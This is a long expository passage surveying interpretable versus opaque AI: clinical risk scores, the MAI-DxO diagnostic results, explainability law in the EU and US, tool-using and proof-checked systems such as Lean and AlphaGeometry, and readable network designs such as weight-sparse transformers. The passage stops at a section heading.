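An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and points using 5,427 recordings from three hospitals. It searches for the best logistic regression with at most six factors and small whole-number weights. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.837 for a regression with 21 variables and unrounded weights. Its predicted and actual risks differed by 2.7% on average, compared with 2.0% for the larger model. A conventional method under the same limits had an error of 8.9%, so the search method reduced this error more than the extra variables did.

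In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) found that the score also predicted seizures in new patients, with an AUC of 0.804 across 2,111 patients at six centers. They then calculated the score from only the first hour of recording. Patients with 0 points had a 3.1% risk of a seizure in the next three days and made up 42% of the patients whose monitoring times the team analyzed. The recommended minimum is one hour of recording for 0 points, 12 hours for 1 point and 24 hours for 2 or more.

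QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* is an online calculator for clinicians, with a warning that the score doesn't apply to patients who have had a cardiac arrest. Researchers have kept finding new uses for the score. For example, *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examined whether it helps predict which critically ill patients will wake up.

2HELPS2B is good evidence that a readable model can be accurate and useful in a hospital. It is less direct evidence on whether readability reduces accuracy, because Struck and colleagues compared it with other regressions, not with a deep network that reads the raw EEG. Five of the six items also require a trained person to recognize a pattern in the recording. The arithmetic is easy to read because that person has already done the perception, which is hard to do with a readable model. Both studies measured how well the score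 predicts seizures, but neither randomly assigned hospitals or patients to use it, so they do not show that using it helped patients.

### MAI-DxO and simulated patients

The most striking medical results of 2026 came from MAI-DxO, an opaque system that uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of the system, published in *Science* on October 22. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system first selects what to ask about the patient's history and what to focus on in the physical exam. It then orders tests, uses the results to revise its list of possible diagnoses, and orders more tests if needed.

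Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 unusually difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short summary and receives other findings only if it requests them. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the cases. Physicians found it in 36% with access to textbooks and online references and in 22% without it. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the difficult cases.

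A 47-point gap is far too large to be explained by chance or small flaws in the test. Some of it arises because Microsoft compared the system with individual generalists, while a hospital would normally bring in specialists for such cases. Even so, the 33-point gap on the emergency cases suggests that the system is good at more than rare cases.

Simulated cases leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard in practice. A published case is complete and has a known answer, and someone has already turned the patient's complaints into clear findings. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them vaguely or leave before the test. A simulation also can't show whether the right diagnosis led to the right treatment, or whether a needless biopsy harmed anyone.

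False positives are also a problem with rare diseases. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a system detects 83% of cases but wrongly suggests the disease in 1% of everyone else. Among a million patients, it would detect 83 cases and produce roughly 10,000 false positives. This problem cannot be measured with a benchmark made entirely of strange cases, where a strange diagnosis is usually correct.

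The epocrates article *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes another study in Science, in which OpenAI's older o1 model consistently outperformed physicians, including on cases from a real emergency department. The article recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them prospectively, meaning on patients whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Microsoft plans such a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

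A doctor can read which questions MAI-DxO asked and which tests it ordered, and can often confirm its diagnosis with another test. Rudin and colleagues exempted some cases in which a human can verify the result, so the trust claim applies less strongly here than to a five-year risk score, which nobody can check at the time. The claim applies more strongly when the system rules out a condition, because the doctor may then never order the test that would have revealed the mistake.

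### Testing outcomes instead of demanding explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued against requiring explanations because existing methods cannot give a reliable reason for a decision about an individual patient. A heat map on a chest X-ray might highlight part of a lung without showing whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume that the network responded to what they would have looked for, so the map can make them trust a bad prediction.

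"The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care" (2021) proposed testing medical AI thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, instead of requiring it to explain its decisions. Medicine already accepts some drugs on this basis. Doctors prescribed acetaminophen for decades with only a partial understanding of how it works, because they had good evidence that it was safe and effective.

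Much of this argument is compatible with Rudin's. She also thought that post hoc explanations were unreliable, but concluded that hospitals should use models that don't need them. Defenders of readable models can add that a test covers only the patients and equipment in it. Equipment matters less for drugs, which usually keep working when a hospital buys a new scanner. For Mirai, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports concordance indices of 0.76 to 0.81 in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. (The concordance index is similar to an AUC but accounts for when each cancer appeared.) In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, the figure for Mexican women was only 0.63. Differences in equipment might partly explain this, but the results for the two brands of machine were too imprecise to settle it.

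However, researchers discovered Mirai's poor performance in Mexico by testing the model, and they could not have measured that performance by reading a model. A readable part such as AsymMirai's red box can help to find the cause of a failure once a test has revealed it. Test results also depend on which mammograms are included. When Donnelly and colleagues removed from the Emory data the diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order because they already suspect a problem, Mirai's five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71, a drop as large as the gap between Mirai and AsymMirai.

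People can also miss errors in a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it badly mispriced an unusual apartment, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. The participants weren't experts, and estimating apartment prices is very different from radiology. Still, this is the right kind of experiment for testing the trust claim, and the result went against it.

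If a hospital has to choose, good outcome evidence from its own patients should count for more than a model's readability, because it directly measures what the hospital cares about. But such evidence is scarce. MAI-DxO does not have it yet, and the studies of AsymMirai and 2HELPS2B did not collect it.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly asked organizations to give people reasons for decisions. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Rudin complained in 2018 that such rules required an explanation, not an interpretable model, and left unclear whether the explanation had to be faithful to the model.

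The EU Court of Justice partly answered that complaint on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

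The judgment doesn't require a readable model, and a lender with a perfectly transparent formula still has to explain it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out for any model, however opaque, by running it again with different inputs. It might find, for example, that raising monthly income from €1,800 to €2,100 turns a refusal into an approval. That explanation is accurate but narrow, because many other changes might also have reversed the decision, and the applicant learns only about the ones the lender chose to try.

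The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds a right to explanation in Article 86. It covers significant decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR rule, it can apply when a person makes the final decision. The organization must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The Act also requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. This requirement does not ban black boxes, since a developer could try to meet it with documentation and post hoc tools.

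The Act originally scheduled most of these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The delay would not change the content of the requirements.

US lenders have had a more specific duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually used, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

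The official commentary on Regulation B describes a way to find the reasons in a scoring system. For each factor $j$, the lender compares the applicant's points $f_j(x_j)$ with the average $\bar f_j$ among applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls,

$$\bar f_j-f_j(x_j).$$

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant who gets 110 points for payment history, where applicants who just passed average 160, and 60 points for length of credit history, where they average 85. The shortfalls are 50 and 25, so payment history is the first reason for the rejection. This calculation is exact for an additive model, such as the one that won Rudin's team a prize in the FICO contest. A black box whose factors interact has no single number of points for each factor, so the lender has to pick a method for dividing up the score, and different methods can produce different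 reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot avoid giving specific reasons by saying that its algorithm is too complicated. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if the agency withdrew the circular. Of these laws, this one comes closest to requiring readable models, because a lender that could not find accurate reasons could not lawfully use the model. In practice, it makes additive models more convenient but does not require them.

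Criminal courts have been more permissive. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided they also received written warnings about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its method.

None of these laws contains either of Rudin's proposed rules. A lender or hospital may use a black box even if a readable model would do equally well, and it doesn't have to find out whether one would. The prediction that regulators would require readable models for high-stakes decisions has so far been wrong, but the laws don't settle whether regulators should require them.

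### Use without trust

Opaque systems have spread even though many people are not willing to trust AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Trust was lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%).

People can reasonably use a system they don't trust, for example to draft an email they will read before sending. The survey also didn't compare readable systems with opaque ones, so it can't show how much trust readability would add. More worrying, 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes. Many of these people could have caught an error in plain text, which is easier to read than any model, but didn't.

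## Hybrid systems that succeeded: tools, code and proof checkers

The most successful hybrids of the 2020s join a language model to an ordinary program that calculates, searches or verifies. The program can do some of the checking that people skip. Marcus counts these systems as a victory for his side, but how far they support his position depends on what the symbolic part does in each one.

### Running code outside the network

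A *code interpreter* is a program that runs other programs. Suppose a user tells a language model that a bakery made 137 trays of 48 rolls, sold 2,750 rolls in the morning and 1,968 in the afternoon, and asks how many are left. The model can write a few lines in Python, a common programming language:

```python
baked = 137 * 48
sold = 2750 + 1968
print(baked - sold)
```

The software around the model sends this code to an ordinary computer, which runs it and returns 1858. The software then adds that number to the model's input, and the model writes its reply. If the code fails, the error message comes back the same way and the model can try again. The interpreter does the multiplication, but the model chooses what to multiply, so if it misreads the question, the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

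*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested code-davinci-002, the model that Zhou and colleagues tested on SCAN, on grade-school word problems with and without a Python interpreter. The model got 65.6% right when the examples in its prompt showed reasoning in words, and 72.0% when they showed reasoning in Python and the interpreter ran the model's code. When the researchers put numbers of up to seven digits into the problems, the scores fell to 23.1% with words and 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's reasoning in words hardly changed when the numbers grew, so the main failure was in the arithmetic.

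The two prompts also differed in style, which might have explained part of the gain. To test this, Gao and colleagues had the model write the program and then work out the result itself. It scored only 23.2% on the original, easier problems, so most of the benefit came from running the code.

### Geometry and the Olympiad

In AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, the symbolic part did more of the reasoning. Olympiad geometry problems often require a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. For example, to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle where AB = AC, one can add the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have matching sides, so their angles match too.

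A symbolic engine can make geometric deductions mechanically, but there are endlessly many points it could add to the diagram. AlphaGeometry's engine first deduces everything it can from the given facts. If that does not prove the goal, a language model suggests one new construction, such as a point, and the engine tries again.

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the language model on about 100 million artificial theorems and proofs generated with the engine. The full system solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, compared with 14 for the engine alone, 18 for the engine with hand-written rules for adding points, and 10 for the best earlier program. Nobody could say why the language model suggested a particular point, but this did little harm because a useless point wastes time without making a false deduction valid.

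In July 2024, an improved AlphaGeometry and a companion system, AlphaProof, solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, finishing one point below a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Within days, Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, presented the two systems as the way forward.

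A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached a gold-medal score with systems that read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a geometry engine or a formal proof language. Both systems solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. Because the proofs were in ordinary language, experts had to read them to grade them. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that also solved five problems, with proofs that a computer could check.

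The language-only results count against the view that a network needs a symbolic system to find a long proof. Stronger evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI reported that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a system for searching through proof strategies. However, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, wrote that humans played a vital role in "discussing, digesting, and improving this proof".

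### What a proof checker guarantees

AI systems can now write proofs faster than experts can read them, so mathematicians and AI companies have turned to symbolic programs to check the work. The most popular is Lean, a programming language in which both a theorem and its proof are code. A relatively small program inside Lean, called the kernel, confirms that every step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems that it has already checked. Here is a complete proof in two lines:

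```lean
theorem five_minus_seven : 5 - 7 = 0 := by
  rfl
```

The first line states the theorem. In the second, `rfl` (short for reflexivity) tells Lean to calculate both sides and confirm that they are the same. Lean accepts this proof, and it is right to do so. Unless the author specifies otherwise, Lean treats 5 and 7 as natural numbers, which have no negatives, and defines subtraction for them by two rules:

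$$n-0=n,\qquad n-(m+1)=\text{pred}(n-m).$$

Here $\text{pred}$ subtracts one from a positive number and leaves zero unchanged. Applying it seven times to 5 gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the author specifies integers instead, the left side is $-2$ and Lean rejects the proof.

The checker guarantees that the statement follows from Lean's definitions and axioms, but not that it means what a reader thinks it means. The mismatch is obvious in this example, but a theorem about fluids or elliptic curves may rest on hundreds of definitions, and a subtle mistake in one of them could make the theorem trivial.

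Authors can also add their own axioms. The developer Mintpath advertises a Lean package as a "machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP", which is still a famous open question in computer science. The package adds two axioms, listed in its description as classical results with published proofs. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from those axioms as written, but someone still has to establish that they are true.

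*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a correct proof. They used a function that extracts part of a string. When the starting position was extremely distant, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. Together, these results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

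The kernel had no flaw. The fake proof used an optional command that makes Lean trust compiled code. Anyone who looked only at the check marks would have been fooled, but listing the axioms the proof depends on shows this trust as an extra axiom. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic research model translated a simplified version of that proof into Lean in 11 days. The result has about 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. An earlier attempt failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them a platform that kept a shared map of which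 theorems depended on which others.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem. That was the most important line for a person to get right. A separate program confirmed that this line matched the statement in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the extra axioms in the P ≠ NP package and the Trail of Bits trick.

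Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, checked the proof independently. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled all the code himself and had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 flagged lines and found that they defined a harmless convenience. He concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely.

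Buzzard also thought that mathematicians learned nothing new about Fermat's theorem from the result, since he had already been 99.9% sure that Wiles was right. The code is not in a form that could be accepted into Mathlib, whose human reviewers already have thousands of submissions waiting. Buzzard still intends to produce a guide that lets people explore the modern proof.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a better test of what checking adds, because here the result itself was new. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a long list of short conditions. It says that for some $\delta>0$, every algorithm needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it by finding an algorithm whose running time the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post (Aaronson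 (2026)), gave as roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

The exponent is $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. Because $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, the exponent eventually falls below $\delta n$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$.

OpenAI also published a Lean proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined what that proof states and found that it expresses the intended result correctly, with a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that the algorithm simply tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Szeider's calculation, not the proof checker, showed that the algorithm doesn't provide a faster way to solve real problems.

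A company's public announcement can also differ from the theorem it has checked. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agents had resolved a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and it later released a Lean proof that took 17 hours to write and verify. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published result was narrower than the announcement suggested. Lean checks only the theorem stated in the file, so people still have to compare that theorem with the announcement.

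### Checking a chatbot against written rules

Outside mathematics, the claims that need checking are usually in ordinary language and must first be translated into logic. Amazon sells a tool for this, Automated Reasoning checks, as part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications. A company uploads a policy document, and a language model converts it into variables and logical rules that the company's staff can read and correct. When a chatbot drafts an answer, language models translate the conversation into the same variables. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks the answer against the rules.

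Air Canada's policy on bereavement fares shows how such a check could work. The rule that the discount is not available after a trip becomes

$$\text{traveled}\rightarrow\neg\,\text{discount}.$$

The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, in effect, that $\text{traveled}$ and $\text{discount}$ could both be true. The solver would find a contradiction, and the airline's software could block the answer or have the chatbot rewrite it. The engineers could also see which rule the answer broke.

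Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) at Amazon tested this approach in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and reported soundness above 99%, meaning the system almost never certified an answer that did not follow from the policy. The solver's steps are exact, so most mistakes come from the translation. To catch them, the system can translate a passage several times and withhold approval if the translations disagree.

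A checker that approved nothing would be perfectly sound, so a buyer also needs to know how many correct answers the system fails to approve. The rules may also leave cases open. For example, under the rule above, it is unclear whether a customer who has flown to a funeral but not yet flown home counts as having traveled. If the policy is out of date, the system will approve answers that are out of date in the same way.

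### The argument over o3 and Grok 4

In July 2025, just after xAI launched Grok 4, Marcus (2025) argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that AI companies had adopted his position without admitting it. GPT-2 was purely a neural network, but OpenAI's o3 could write Python and have an interpreter run it. Chollet had already called this combination obviously neurosymbolic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had mocked hybrids in 2018 and said that recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside", but Marcus replied that a code interpreter is such a program.

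Part of his evidence was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. Researchers at Apple had language models solve it without code, and the models failed at eight disks. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n-1$ moves, which is 255 for eight. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would complete all 255 in about 8% of attempts. A few lines of code solve the puzzle for any number of disks, and another group found that models such as o3 did much better when they could write that code. Marcus returned to the puzzle in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*.

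He thought a chart from the Grok 4 launch settled the matter. It showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Without tools, the scores rose more slowly as xAI used more computation for training. By xAI's figures, tools raised Grok 4's score from 25.4% to 38.6%.

The chart is weaker evidence than the puzzle. The tools included web search as well as Python, so some of the gain came from looking things up, and we can learn little about symbolic reasoning from that part. Marcus noted that the units on the computation axis were unclear. DARPA's sketch of accuracy and explainability has the same fault. The apparent leveling off also did not last. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools, about as much as Grok 4 had scored with them.

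Critics also accused Marcus of changing what he meant by a hybrid. In the discussion thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called the essay a surrender and said that if a Python interpreter was enough, the big AI companies had been "winning" for Marcus's side since 2022. The accusation is partly unfair, because Marcus had described deep learning as one tool among many back in 2018. But in 2020 he had asked for systems that build and update explicit models of the world, which requires much more than a calculator. He conceded in the 2025 essay that AI still lacked good ways to do this, and that attaching an interpreter to a language model was not enough integration. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) acknowledges in a footnote that people debate whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver.

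Sutton remained skeptical of hybrid systems. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* quotes him as saying that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". It also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

The results fit Sutton's essay better than the argument over labels suggests. He warned against building in human knowledge of a problem, and a Python interpreter contains no knowledge of bakeries or disks, so the network has to learn what program to write. AlphaGeometry's engine, with its specialized rules of geometry, is closer to what he warned against, and general models matched and then passed its makers' Olympiad results within about 18 months. Lean's kernel contains the rules of logic but no method for finding a proof. It also gives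 quick, reliable feedback on as many attempts as a developer can afford, which helps the kind of large-scale learning that Sutton favored.

Marcus was right that symbolic tools help networks with long, exact procedures, but the proofs that networks wrote in natural language alone are evidence against his view that they could not reason well without such tools.

### Checkable outputs from opaque networks

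Whether people call these systems neurosymbolic matters little to the trust claim. A symbolic part can make a network's output checkable while the network stays as opaque as before. Nobody can follow how Anthropic's model arrived at the steps of the proof of Fermat's theorem, but readers can trust the proof without knowing this if the theorem is stated correctly and the checker is reliable.

Checking can replace a readable model only if someone can state precisely what a correct output is and a program can test for it. Proofs meet both conditions. An airline's refund rules come close, but they must first be translated into a form a program can check. A prediction that a woman has a 3% risk of breast cancer within five years meets neither condition, because no set of rules determines the right number. A hospital can use a code interpreter for the arithmetic and still have no way to check whether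 the network read the mammogram correctly. The decisions that most concerned Rudin, such as those about bail and medical risk, mostly can't be checked by a program either.

A proof written in explicit symbols can still be too long to read in practice. Every line of the Fermat proof is a definite logical statement or instruction, and a person with enough training could follow any one of them. But reading all 13 million lines at one per second would take about 150 days without a break.

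## Neural networks built to be readable, and what they cost

Advocates of interpretable models wanted people to be able to read the network itself when no program could check its predictions. Researchers have tried to make networks readable by restricting what they may compute. Mild restrictions reduce accuracy only slightly but leave most of the network opaque. A much stricter design makes parts of small networks readable down to single connections, but the networks then need at least a hundred times as much computation.

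### Prototype networks

*This Looks Like That* (Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) proposed ProtoPNet, a readable network for images. An ordinary image network converts a photograph into a grid of feature vectors, lists of numbers that each describe one region, and then mixes them in ways nobody can follow. ProtoPNet must compare the regions with stored examples, called prototypes, and base its prediction on the resemblance. For cardinals, one prototype might be the crest of a particular bird in the training photographs.

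If $z$ is the feature vector of a region and $p_j$ is a prototype, the network scores the best match anywhere in the picture and adds up the weighted scores for each class $k$:

$$s_j=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\eta},\qquad \text{score}_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,s_j.$$

The constant $\eta$ is tiny, so $s_j$ is large when some region is very close to the prototype and near zero when none is. If a region of a new photograph matches the cardinal's crest with a score of 4 and the weight is 1.2, the match adds 4.8 points to the score for "cardinal". Training periodically moves each prototype onto the nearest region of a training photograph, so the software can display that region. A person can see which regions matched which examples and how many points each match contributed.

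Chen and colleagues reported that their prototype networks were within a few percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary networks with the same underlying design. Combining several prototype networks recovered most of the difference but left a person with more matches to read.

The points are exact, but the network measures resemblance using features that nobody can read. AsymMirai's red box on a mammogram has the same limitation. Someone who sees two crests side by side will assume, perhaps wrongly, that the network matched their color or shape. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that almost invisible changes to a photograph could make the network match a prototype to an unrelated part of the picture. Compressing the image file could also change the similarity scores.

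Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed a fix in *This Looks Like That, Because...* (2020). They altered an image's color, shape or texture and measured how much the similarity changed, which indicates what a match depends on. This is useful, but it gives post hoc explanations of a model that Chen and colleagues had designed to make them unnecessary.

Prototypes can also make people too trusting. *HIVE*, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2021), tested several kinds of visual explanation, including prototypes. Participants tended to believe a prediction was correct after seeing its explanation, even when the prediction was wrong. Similarly, in the experiment with apartment prices, people who could see the model were worse at noticing its bad mistakes.

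### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made networks explain themselves in words instead of pictures. The network first uses the image $x$ to predict a list of named concepts $c$, and then uses only those concepts to predict the answer $y$:

$$x\ \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ }\ c\ \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ }\ y.$$

Training requires images that people have labeled with both the concepts and the answer, and it combines two losses:

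$$\sum_i\ \text{Loss}_y\big(\psi(\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,\text{Loss}_c\big(\phi(x_i),\,c_i\big).$$

$\text{Loss}_y$ penalizes wrong answers, $\text{Loss}_c$ penalizes wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is the severity of the arthritis. If the network misses a bone spur, a radiologist who sees it can correct that one concept and get a new prediction.

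Koh and colleagues found that these networks graded knee X-rays about as accurately as ordinary ones and identified bird species slightly less accurately. The loss stayed small only with a good list of concepts and enough labels. With a poor list, the bottleneck discards information needed for the prediction.

A network can compensate for a poor list of concepts through *leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. The value is usually a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, so the network can learn to output 0.83 for one species with a yellow wing and 0.87 for another. A reader would take both scores to mean "yellow wing", but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart.

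Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They gave a network only two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. From the scores for those two concepts, it did much better than chance at predicting whether other digits were odd or even. Leakage therefore makes accuracy a misleading measure of the trade-off between readability and performance, since a network may stay accurate by being less readable than it looks.

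Designers can prevent most leakage by passing on only a yes or no for each concept, or by training the predictor on the true concept labels, but accuracy then tends to fall. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common compromise, a hybrid bottleneck that gives the predictor a second, unlabeled channel for whatever the concepts miss. This recovers performance, but part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts a person can read.

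### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Language is harder to fit into either design, because nobody can list in advance everything a sentence might depend on. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the network's connections and hoped that readable concepts would emerge, instead of trying to choose the concepts.

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron takes input from many channels, so following one step of a computation means following thousands of connections. The OpenAI team forced almost all weights to be exactly zero. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training begins with a normal network. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number it keeps.

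The researchers trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and channels that could still do the task to a fixed standard when everything else was frozen at its average value. At equal overall loss, the circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. Disabling the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the parts the network used for the task.

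One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head, a part of the transformer that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the quoted text, where the signal determines which mark the network writes.

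A person can check this algorithm as easily as a short computer program. Another circuit controls whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Because a long list dilutes the average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary networks of similar ability.

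This is the best example in this line of research of what Rudin hoped to gain from readable models, because someone read the model, found a fault and predicted a failure. But the tasks were tiny, and the team studied three circuits by hand, which it chose because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The channels in the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thought it would be hard to trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

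Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on text the language model had not seen. To pass, a rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect without covering more than half of the text.

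About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from an OpenAI sparse network passed reliably. The fairest comparison is between another pair of networks with the same architecture and training text. There, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed in the sparse network and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks still have no short description that works. Some may be understandable only in groups, which this test would miss.

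Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The main reason is that computer chips are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. Training also leaves many neurons that never activate. The team expected to reduce the waste but not eliminate it, and thought such networks were "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". The researchers also had trouble keeping networks readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

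Making a network wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its loss and its readability. The team therefore hoped to build readable networks about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, mainly to learn what to look for inside ordinary networks.

### Steerling-8B

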